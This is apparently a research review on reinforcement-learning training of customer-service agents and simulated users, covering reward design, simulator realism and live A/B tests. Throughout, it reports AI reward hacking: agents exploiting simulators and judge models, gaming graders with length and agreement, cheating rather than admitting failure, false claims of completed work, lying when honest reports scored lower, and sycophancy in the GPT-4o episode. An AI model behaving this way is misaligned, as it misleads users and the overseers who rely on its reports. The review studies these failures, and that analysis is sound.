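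Training can address the same fault. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a simulated user earns a bonus for ending the conversation once it has covered all the parts of its goal and an equal penalty for ending it earlier. It gets neither if it never ends the conversation. The complete reward is:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

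Quality is either 0 or 1, so a simulated user that fails the basic quality check earns nothing for ending at the right time.

These papers describe faults and repairs, but there seems to be no published training experiment in which a service agent learned to make simulated customers leave early. One reason may be that τ²-bench's database check discourages it, because the agent fails if the customer leaves before it sends the $80. The agent could gain from a promise that sends the customer away if the reward counted every closed chat without a complaint as a success, or if the correct outcome was to change nothing.

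A reward can also encourage an agent to prolong the conversation. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), the simulated user estimates the probability p that it will end the conversation, and the agent's immediate reward is 1 − p. This may suit an agent whose purpose is conversation, but in customer service, the customer should want to leave once the agent has solved her problem. For example, an agent that ends the chat in two turns by giving a refund, with p at 0.1 and then 0.9, would receive a total reward of 1.0, while an agent that pleasantly delays for eight turns, with p at 0.1 each time, would receive 7.2.

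### One simulator at two temperatures

The main evidence on predictable phrasing comes from an experiment by Zeng and colleagues at Baidu, in which the agent's reward is based on a check of the database. They trained the same agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and changed only the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how much its choice of words varies. At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks each word or piece of a word according to its estimated probabilities. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two continuations have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, they have about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At 0.1, the simulated customer therefore nearly always gives the same answer to the same message.

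Zeng and colleagues trained the agent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on a subset of their tasks, without the imitation stage that came first in their main experiment. They tested it periodically during training on τ²-bench with two simulated customers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1.

| Simulator's temperature in training | Training reward | τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 | τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 |
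|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher and faster to level off | High and stable | Rises, then falls; in retail, peaks around steps 600–700 and then drops sharply |
| 1.0 | Lower | No sign of decline | Stable or improving; eventually better than the agent trained at 0.1 |

The paper plots these scores as curves without stating their values, so only the timing of the retail peak has a figure.

The higher training reward would not be suspicious on its own, because a predictable simulated user is easier to deal with and makes it easier for GRPO to identify which of the agent's replies made a difference. The decline with GPT-4.1 is more important. After the peak, further training made the agent worse at serving GPT-4.1 while its scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, so a developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have seen no reason to stop training.

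The agent earned its reward only if the database ended up in the correct state, so it could not succeed by impressing a grader. In that respect, the experiment supports the argument in *MUA-RL* that a reward based only on the final outcome reduces reward hacking, since the agent gains nothing from tool calls that are correctly formatted but useless. But the database check covers only the final state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that made DeepSeek-V3.2 give extra hints or more favorable answers. The agent could then make the right database changes using information it had obtained in a way that would not work with another customer.

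They infer this from the curves and show no conversations in which it happens. Ordinary overfitting could produce similar curves: the agent might have become so used to one way of speaking that it misunderstood GPT-4.1, without learning to extract hints. They also seem to have done only one training run at each temperature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a predictable simulator can make an agent worse with other simulated users, but weaker evidence of how this happens.

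The same paper's main result also came from training and testing with DeepSeek-V3.2, the combination in which the decline didn't show in the smaller experiment. It is reassuring that the main training used a temperature of 1.0, since the agent trained at that temperature in the smaller experiment maintained its performance with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 is also a language model, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test either agent with people.

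They recommend more varied simulators, including different underlying models, diverse personas and customers who behave imperfectly. However, variety and difficulty may have different effects. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) made simulated customers harder to serve by letting only part of each reply reach the agent. Agents trained this way served such customers no better than agents trained on complete replies, whether the difficulty was constant, mixed or gradually changed. Cutting replies short removes information the agent needs to earn its reward, whereas a higher temperature varies the wording without necessarily removing information.

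### Graders that favor length and agreement

When a judge model provides the reward, an agent can exploit the judge without affecting the simulated user. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives the clearest list of such exploits. Its model was trained to write like a person in a conversation, so it was closer to a simulated user than to a service agent. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

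The trained model wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word, confirmed details that nobody had questioned and asked unnecessary questions. It also used parentheses to fit several possible replies into one message. A version that reasoned before replying became excessively polite and agreeable. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

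The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers considered too expensive to use as the judge during training. A stronger judge therefore seems harder to fool with tricks developed against a weaker one. This doesn't show that it would resist a model trained directly against it, because that model could find the stronger judge's own weaknesses.

In a related comparison for customer service, Deng and colleagues trained one questioner on the information it obtained and a second on a judge model's ranking of its questions. Both raised the success rate on retail tasks by 1.8 points. On airline tasks, which neither had trained on, the questioner trained with the judge lowered the success rate from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the other raised it to 17.3%. With only 50 airline tasks, the drop amounts to about three tasks per run. The result suggests that questions a judge model ranks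 highly may not help the customer, but it doesn't show which feature of the questions caused the judge to misrank them.

### Training with nobody to return to

A training environment can also teach bad habits because it has no simulated user. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), an essay about why AI agents so often cheat on tasks, argues this mainly about coding. An agent that has tried every legitimate approach could tell the user that it is stuck, but an environment that has no user and rewards only finished tasks never rewards that report. Over many such tasks, the agent would learn never to stop, and as it became more capable, it would find smaller and smaller gaps in the checks.

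Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a task. Seven honestly admit failure and get a reward of 0, while one fools the check and gets 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the attempt that cheated has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt has one of −0.38. If all eight attempts honestly admit failure, every advantage is 0. An honest admission of failure therefore never has a positive advantage, and it has a negative one whenever another attempt in the group succeeds by cheating.

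Developers can add tasks on which giving up is correct, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist, but the essay argues that this may not be enough. If the agent can always discover the problem early in these tasks, it may learn to admit failure only early, not after hours of work. Companies also get their environments from many suppliers, whose simulated users may reward different behavior when the agent needs to ask a question, refuse or admit that it is stuck. The agent would then have no consistent rule to learn and would keep working on the task by default.

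The essay's author calls this argument speculative and has no direct evidence that simulated users in company training are careless or inconsistent. The author also proposes other explanations, such as training on tasks so difficult that the model develops something that functions like desperation, and bets that a few people with access to a tenth or a fifth of the environments companies use could probably find the cause within two months.

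Some evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported reducing false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have done a complete review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had not done one. The impossible tasks may have covered too few situations, as the essay would predict, but the result could also have other causes.

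A customer-service agent in training usually has a simulated user it can report a problem to, but this helps only if the reward gives credit for reporting it. Suppose the payment system is down and the expected database state includes $80 on the customer's card. An agent that admits it can't send the money and one that falsely says it has sent it both score 0. In Williams and colleagues' booking environment, honest reports scored lower than lies, and the agent stopped making honest reports.

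## Attempts to build more faithful simulated users

One response to such exploits is to improve the simulated user. Since July 2025, several groups have trained language models to play users more faithfully, mostly by reinforcement learning. Developers who use reinforcement learning must choose a reward for the simulator. It might measure whether the simulated customer pursues her goal, whether her messages look human, or whether the conversation ends as a real one did. The simulator can exploit this reward, just as an agent can exploit a simulator.

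### Keeping track of the goal

Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations with two small models to see how simulators lose track of their goals. In 33% of the failures, the simulator confused parts of its goal, for example by returning an item it should have exchanged. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, for example by inventing credit card details the customer was not supposed to have. In 21%, it ended the conversation too early or never ended it.

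One remedy is a checklist, in which a language model splits the simulated user's written goal into parts and updates the status of each part after every turn. For a customer with a broken grinder, the task "get $80 back on the card" starts as incomplete. A rule of behavior such as "never accept store credit" starts as aligned and switches permanently to misaligned if the customer gives in once. A task can also be marked as attempted if the customer did her part but the agent failed.

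Mehri and colleagues first showed the simulator this checklist before each message. They then had a 70-billion-parameter model play 1,000 users with the checklist and write out its reasoning, and fine-tuned smaller models on the results to track the goal unaided. Finally, they trained these models with GRPO. A message earned 0.5 points for each of five conditions it met: fitting the user's profile, obeying the rules of behavior, pursuing the tasks, pursuing their detailed requirements and expressing the user's preferences.

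Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate across the five kinds of goal from 81.8% to 91.2% on τ-bench's airline tasks, which were not in the training data. On the retail tasks the average rose from 82.8% to 85.7%, no better than the 85.8% the untrained model reached when shown the checklist. On a harder set of booking tasks it rose from 72.9% to 80.0%, although the simulator's consistency with the user's profile fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. The simulator pursued its tasks in 99.7% of those cases, up from 86.1%.

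The same kind of language-model tracker supplied both the reward and the final score. People agreed with 85.7% of its judgments overall, but with only 72.7% of those on rules of behavior, such as refusing store credit or revealing little. The reward also had no term for how human the simulated user sounded.

### Copying users' words or their reasons

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM-8B by training a model to predict the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. (This is a separate paper from the one on simulators that rate the assistant.) Training increased the probability that the model gives to the message the real user wrote next, or to ending the conversation where the real user stopped. GPT-4o summarized each user's aim without the details, so that a developer could later assign the simulator a task without specifying the wording.

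UserLM-8B wrote much more like a person than a prompted model did. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B was also harder to distract, which matters when simulating a customer who wants a refund and is offered store credit. In a test where the assistant admitted it didn't know the answer to the user's question and suggested something else, UserLM-8B kept to its question 94.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o.

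When GPT-4o was the assistant on math and coding tasks, it scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate. However, UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in its task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and it was far more likely to add demands of its own, such as requiring a function to be named "rabbit". Real users add demands too, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't separate realistic difficulty from bad instructions. The low success rates with fine-tuned simulators on τ-bench raised the same problem.

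A simulator trained to copy users' words may also learn their phrasing but miss their opinions. For example, it might miss the disagreement in "bad idea" or a sarcastic reply. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found that fine-tuned models matched people's tone but frequently expressed the opposite opinion. They therefore reward the simulator for working out the person's state of mind. The simulator describes the user's belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating, and a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the description fits what the real person wrote. The judge also scores complete replies, but that score alone would be ambiguous because a reply with the right emotion and the wrong stance could earn as much as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion.

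The data were 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, Reddit posts, business emails and WildChat messages. Agreement with the real responses was low. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, while the same base model scored 10.4 when trained only on the scores for its replies. HumanLM's gain was smallest on conversations with an assistant, the category closest to customer service, where it scored 6.08 and the best alternative scored 5.83.

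In a separate test, 111 people each replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar for 41.4% of them, ahead of 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. (The paper gives both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.)

The judge can compare a state of mind only with what the customer wrote, so the method is limited for customers who hide their annoyance, and more data of this kind would not remove that limit. If an annoyed customer wrote "ok, fine", a simulator that describes her as content will probably score better than one that describes her as fed up.

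### Matching how conversations end

Whether a customer stays or leaves is easier to observe than her state of mind. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 8,040 real customer-service conversations from a mobile app where merchants in fields such as healthcare and car sales answer questions. Each conversation ends when the user either leaves contact details, which counts as a conversion, or drops out. Claude 4.5 Sonnet read the complete conversations and scored each user turn for how inclined the user seemed to go ahead.

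After fine-tuning on these conversations, the simulator practices with a fixed assistant. It earns reward for correctly formatted output, for ending with the same inclination score as the real user, and for following a similar path to that point. The last part is:

path reward = exp(−α × (D + β × difference in number of turns) ÷ T) × η

D is the total difference between the simulated and real scores after dynamic time warping, which aligns the two sequences despite differences in pace. T is the number of turns in the real conversation, and η lowers the reward if the simulated scores hardly change. Suppose the real scores are 2, 3 and 5, the simulated scores are 2, 2, 3 and 5, and α and β are both 1. Both simulated 2s are matched to the real 2, so D is 0, and the one extra turn reduces the reward to exp(−1/3), or 0.72. If the simulated scores were 2, 2 and 2, D would be 4 and the reward would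 be at most 0.26.

In the test conversations, 51.2% of real users converted. The table shows how often simulated users converted and how often a simulated user's outcome matched that of the real user it was playing.

| Simulated user | Conversion rate | Outcome matches the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| HumanLM, trained on the same data | 13.2% | 57.4% |
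| TRACER-7B after fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| TRACER-7B | 50.5% | 79.2% |

The fourth row shows that sounding human is different from deciding like a human. When annotators saw a real conversation beside one simulated by a prompted general-purpose model, they identified the real one more than 98% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 61.8% with the version of TRACER that had only been fine-tuned, but that version's simulated users converted at less than a quarter of the real rate. After reinforcement learning, the annotators' accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

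TRACER is the most relevant of these simulators to customer service, because it learned from people with needs of their own and its accuracy was measured against what they did. But a conversion means that the user left a phone number, which is the merchant's goal, and a user may leave one without getting her question answered. An agent rewarded for simulated conversions would therefore learn to collect phone numbers. When seven assistants talked to TRACER, their conversion rates had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a judge model's ratings of their replies, but with only seven assistants this could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring both conversion rates and reply quality.

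### Simulators that fool their own judges

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the model that learned to write long monologues and repeated affirmations was rewarded by a judge model. The judge gave each reply up to 1 point for how close it was in meaning to what the real person had said, and up to 1 point for how much of the real person's information it contained. Adding text can raise the second score but never lower it. The researchers had also considered scoring intention and style but dropped both because even a strong judge agreed poorly with people on them, so the model exploited the criteria on which the judge had seemed most trustworthy.

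The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 points for a model that replied directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but both models became worse at predicting real replies. The average log-probability of those replies (closer to zero is better) was −3.56 before training and fell to −4.4 and −10.2, respectively. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. They chose the untrained model's reply in 36.5% of comparisons and never chose a reply from either judge-trained model.

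Training without a judge worked much better. A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time. Fine-tuning on the real replies brought the win rate to 47.25%, and training the model to reason first, with a reward for reasoning that made the real reply more probable, brought it to 49.75%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, kept the judge but changed its question. (This is a fourth Wang-led group, based mainly at MIT.) The judge sees a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one is to be the real person's. A 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is:

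reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

Every rating of 5 or more therefore receives the same 0.67. Wang and colleagues added the cap because in early runs the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. They regard this as a sign of exploitation.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chats with assistants and on Reddit discussions, then asked 360 people to pick out the real replies. On the chats, people chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time (±5 points), which Wang and colleagues count as an improvement over the 49% for the fine-tuned model they started from. By the reasoning behind their own cap, however, the target is 50%, and the fine-tuned model was already within a point of that. A simulator whose replies are chosen more often than real ones has probably learned what readers expect a person to write. The gain on Reddit,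 from 41% to 50%, is more convincing, although training with a reward for similarity to the real reply worked as well there (52%).

The third approach replaces the judge model with a discriminator, a small classifier trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, from October 2026, uses one to train UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM-8B. The simulator receives a naturalness point when the discriminator classifies its conversation as more likely real than simulated. In early runs with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness score within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

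The researchers then used three detectors to compare several versions: one trained separately for each simulator, one trained on all the simulators, and Pangram. A conversation passed if at least one detector failed to flag it as simulated.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| Judge model, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Judge model, choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% |
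| None | 42.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

A poor naturalness reward was therefore worse than none. Retraining worked because the discriminator kept learning the simulator's newest patterns. Half of its training examples came from the latest 25 steps and the rest from earlier ones, so old patterns weren't rewarded again.

The 71.8% pass rate is only slightly above the 68.2% the simulator reached after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning also made the simulator easier for two of the three detectors to recognize. The average probability they gave its conversations of being real fell from 25.3% to 9.4% with the detector trained for that simulator, and from 50.7% to 36.1% with the general one. Only Pangram's score improved. Retraining prevented a collapse, but the claim that naturalness did not suffer depends on counting a conversation as natural if it fools even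 one detector.

### Sounding human and staying on task

UserLM-2.0 loses some naturalness because its reward also requires it to convey its goal. A judge model checks the conversation against a detailed list of the goal's parts, while the simulator sees only a more abstract version, so it can't score well by reciting its instructions. The table gives results on 2,000 goals from WildChat. A valid conversation conveys at least 80% of the goal, passes the naturalness test, ends properly and avoids basic faults such as repeating the instructions word for word.

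| User | Share of goal conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
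| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

Prompted models stay on task but don't sound human, and the older fine-tuned simulators have the opposite problem. The same trade-off appears within UserLM-2.0. Without the naturalness reward, it conveyed slightly more of its goal (90.4%) but passed as natural only 42.0% of the time. Without the rewards for conveying the goal and ending on time, it passed as natural 81.2% of the time but properly ended only 30.3% of its conversations.

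Part of the reason is that real users reveal their goals gradually. In conversations of up to six turns, real users had conveyed 56% of the goal after their first message, while two prompted models had conveyed 70% to 77%. A simulator that holds information back as people do has more chances to leave it out. When the goal had one part, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, but when it had seven, only 13% were, compared with 82% of real conversations. Customer-service tasks with several items and conditions are at the difficult end of this range.

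The 80% threshold is also lenient for customer service. A simulated customer who conveys four of her five requirements can pass even if the one she omits is that she won't take store credit. Staying on task involves more than one ability, since UserLM-8B resisted distraction better than GPT-4o but left out more of what it was supposed to say.

Which fault matters more depends on where the agent's reward comes from. If a program checks the database, a simulated customer who forgets a requirement can turn a good rollout into a failure, and GRPO will then make replies that were fine less likely. In that case, a stilted customer who states her requirements correctly probably does less harm. In open-ended writing, where no single omission decides the result, Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator produced the better assistant despite its poor record on this point.

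### When the agent changes

Even a simulator that does well on both counts was trained on conversations with particular assistants. UserLM-8B, UserLM-2.0 and Suh and colleagues' simulator were all trained on versions of WildChat, in which people talk to OpenAI's models. If the grinder shop's old agent always began by offering store credit, a simulator trained on its chats has to extrapolate to predict how customers respond to a new agent that sends the $80 immediately.

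Results from Naous and colleagues indirectly show how much a change of setting matters. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about each token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. UserLM-8B's perplexity was 4.3 for new users in WildChat and 7.4 for users in PRISM, another collection of chats with language models. But the two collections differ in their users and topics as well as their assistants, so the increase isn't due to the assistants alone.

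TRACER rewards a simulated customer for ending the conversation as the real customer did, so the reward explicitly depends on the old agent. That is reasonable while the agent stays the same. If a developer continued training the simulator with a better agent and the same archive, the simulated customer would lose reward whenever the better agent won it over but the real customer had dropped out. The simulator would then hide the improvement, as in Tennenholtz and colleagues' example of product recommendations.

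Some evidence suggests that a simulator can nevertheless judge unfamiliar assistants. Chen and colleagues had people play users in 100 of the situations in which TRACER had talked to the seven assistants. The rankings of the assistants by conversion rate with people and with TRACER had a correlation of 0.955. However, these people were playing a role, and the assistants had not been trained against TRACER, so the assistants could not have learned to exploit its faults. UserLM-2.0 was trained and tested with only one assistant.

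Developers have three main ways to limit the problem. One is to start from a real conversation and simulate only a short continuation, as CollabLLM does with its two-turn look-ahead. If the reward comes at the end and the simulator's error per turn is constant, simulating two turns instead of ten cuts the error bound to a fifth. But the developer must score an unfinished conversation, which usually requires another prediction. The starting conversations also come from the old agent, so the new one gets little practice in situations that only its own earlier replies would create.

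Training with several simulators at once protects against faults that they don't share. Suppose one simulated customer accepts a repeated offer of store credit 90% of the time and two others accept it 30% and 40% of the time, while all three are satisfied with a card refund 60% of the time. An agent trained only with the first would learn to repeat the offer. An agent trained with all three would learn to send the refund, because the offer's average acceptance rate is only about 53%. As with cross-simulator testing, this doesn't protect against gaps that the simulators share, and the three WildChat simulators may well share some. Disagreement between simulators still shows the developer where more real conversations are needed.

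The remaining option is to give the new agent to a small share of customers and retrain the simulator on what they write. (UserLM-2.0 also retrains repeatedly, but it updates the discriminator as the simulator changes and keeps the same real conversations.) Only this method supplies customers' actual responses to the new agent. It is also the slowest method, it exposes some customers to the agent's mistakes, and the developer has to repeat it as the agent changes. Short continuations and multiple simulators can limit the effect of simulator errors between rounds, but they can't reveal a reaction that appears in none of the data. None of the projects described here retrained its simulator on people's conversations with a newly trained agent, so the case for doing so is theoretical.

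## Live tests of models trained on user approval

A company can give a new agent to some of its customers to check whether they react as the simulated user or satisfaction predictor predicted. The usual method is an A/B test, in which a program randomly assigns each user to one of two models. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the models. These users also have problems of their own to solve, unlike the paid participants who played customers on τ-bench.

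### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In the most detailed published case, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained versions of its chatbot to earn more heart reactions. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

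Han and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to read up to ten turns of conversation and estimate the probability that the latest reply would get a heart. The training data contained a million replies. At the natural rate, only about a thousand would have had hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. On later conversations, the predictor scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. However, it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

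They therefore combined the reward for hearts with two others, for helpfulness and safety, from models trained on annotators' judgments. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely.

Han and colleagues also checked the predictor against past A/B tests. It scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. None of these versions had been trained on the predictor's scores, so none had learned to exploit its faults. The A/B test of the newly trained versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts, was therefore a harder test of the predictor.

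| Weight on hearts | Predictor's average score | Change in hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

As predicted, both trained versions earned more hearts in the live test, and the version with the higher predicted score earned the most. The live gains were smaller than the increases in predicted score, but those scores came from a fixed set of prompts and were not meant as exact forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can write many. Even the larger gain is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128.

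The trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye after every message, such as when a user kept typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. They didn't see this repetition at the lower weight, though "bye" still became almost three times as common.

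The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may well want warmth. But the same training lowered the helpfulness score, and a customer asking about her $80 would be worse off if the agent wished her a lovely day instead of asking for the order number.

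Han and colleagues report that helpfulness dropped by 4% for one version and 16% for the other. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, so its scale has no natural zero. The drop was also measured offline. The published live results cover only hearts, so they don't show whether users found the replies less useful.

They don't show that more users stayed either. Hearts and staying could be linked only because people who enjoy the chatbot do both. Even if hearts cause people to stay, a 28% gain adds only 0.028 percentage points to the share of replies with a heart. At the rate Han and colleagues found, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, far too little for this test to detect.

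Han and colleagues limited the exploitation by trying different weights. They also suggest a stricter remedy, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, because a plain weighted sum lets a reply make up for being less helpful by being more charming.

### A favorable test before a withdrawal

A month before Meta's study appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. A reply written during training has no rating from a user, so the company presumably used a model to predict one.

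Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. But the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI chose the favorable test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

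OpenAI began rolling out the new model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause, saying that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.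 The feedback reward "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the feedback reward and left the other changes in place, so they don't establish how much of the behavior the reward caused. The accounts also don't give the weight of the reward, the size and length of the A/B tests, or the share of users who gave a thumbs-up before and after launch.

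Without that last figure, the episode doesn't show that the A/B tests failed to predict approval. They may have correctly predicted that users would rate the new model well. The more likely mistake was treating those ratings as sufficient evidence that the model was good for users. If so, a larger test with the same measures would have led to the same wrong conclusion, with greater confidence.

The changes OpenAI announced are consistent with this reading. The company said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests and let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, it also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

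### Forecasts from simulated customers

Hearts and thumbs come from real users, but some agents are trained against simulated customers. Published live tests of these agents are hard to find, although companies may run them without publishing the results. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical gain. Yang and colleagues trained a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, against a simulated customer fine-tuned on 10,000 real conversations. The agent made a sale in 24.4% of its conversations, compared with 22.9% for one trained with GRPO, but the buyers were also simulated. As evidence that the simulated customer was realistic, the paper reports that GPT-4.1 rated it slightly above human experts (4.897 against 4.885), but this doesn't show that real customers would buy.

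A customer-service project at Keeta, Meituan's international food-delivery business, comes closer to comparing predicted and live results. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller in-house model. The team used simulated customers to decide which versions to release, but not as a source of reward. Each version attempted 559 simulated cases, and the resulting conversations were inspected separately for errors. The combined score averages the pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed error. Each version then served real customers alongside GPT-5.4. Live satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that were four or five stars out of five.

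| Model | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed errors | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| Version 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 points |
| Version 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 points |
| Version 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 points |
| Version 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 points |
| Version 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 points |
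| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | 96.1 | – |

Version 1 did better than version 0 on both offline measures, but its live deficit was larger. This could be chance, because the published significance tests imply a margin of error of roughly 4 points on each live difference, and version 1 served customers for only a week. Across all six versions, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with live satisfaction, compared with 0.37 for the simulated pass rate alone (both calculated from the table). But six versions is a small sample, and any two measures that improve over time will tend to correlate.

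The forecast also held for the last version. Its combined score was almost the same as GPT-5.4's, and customers were about equally satisfied with the two models. The pass rate alone would have suggested that the new model was still worse. The inspection alone could also be misleading. One experimental version had the lowest error rate of the training methods compared, at 1.9%, but only because it transferred customers to a human in the first turn. This problem was clear from the simulated cases, where it passed only 15%.

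Jiang and colleagues identified the first mistake in each failed conversation and trained the model on a checked correction. They chose not to train on predicted satisfaction because ratings are rare, ratings also reflect late couriers and bad food, and an agent could exploit a judge model.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a five-month test of a sales agent, Javo, on 100 websites. Javo had been trained on real sales conversations, including pairs of replies in which one had been followed by progress towards a sale and the other had not. With a simulated customer, it scored 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for the best general-purpose model. Based partly on such gaps, Tannenbaum predicted before seeing the live results that Javo would convert 8% to 25% more of the visitors who used the chat than an agent built on a leading general-purpose model. The observed gain was 21.6%.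 Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher than with no agent, slightly above the predicted range of 3% to 9%.

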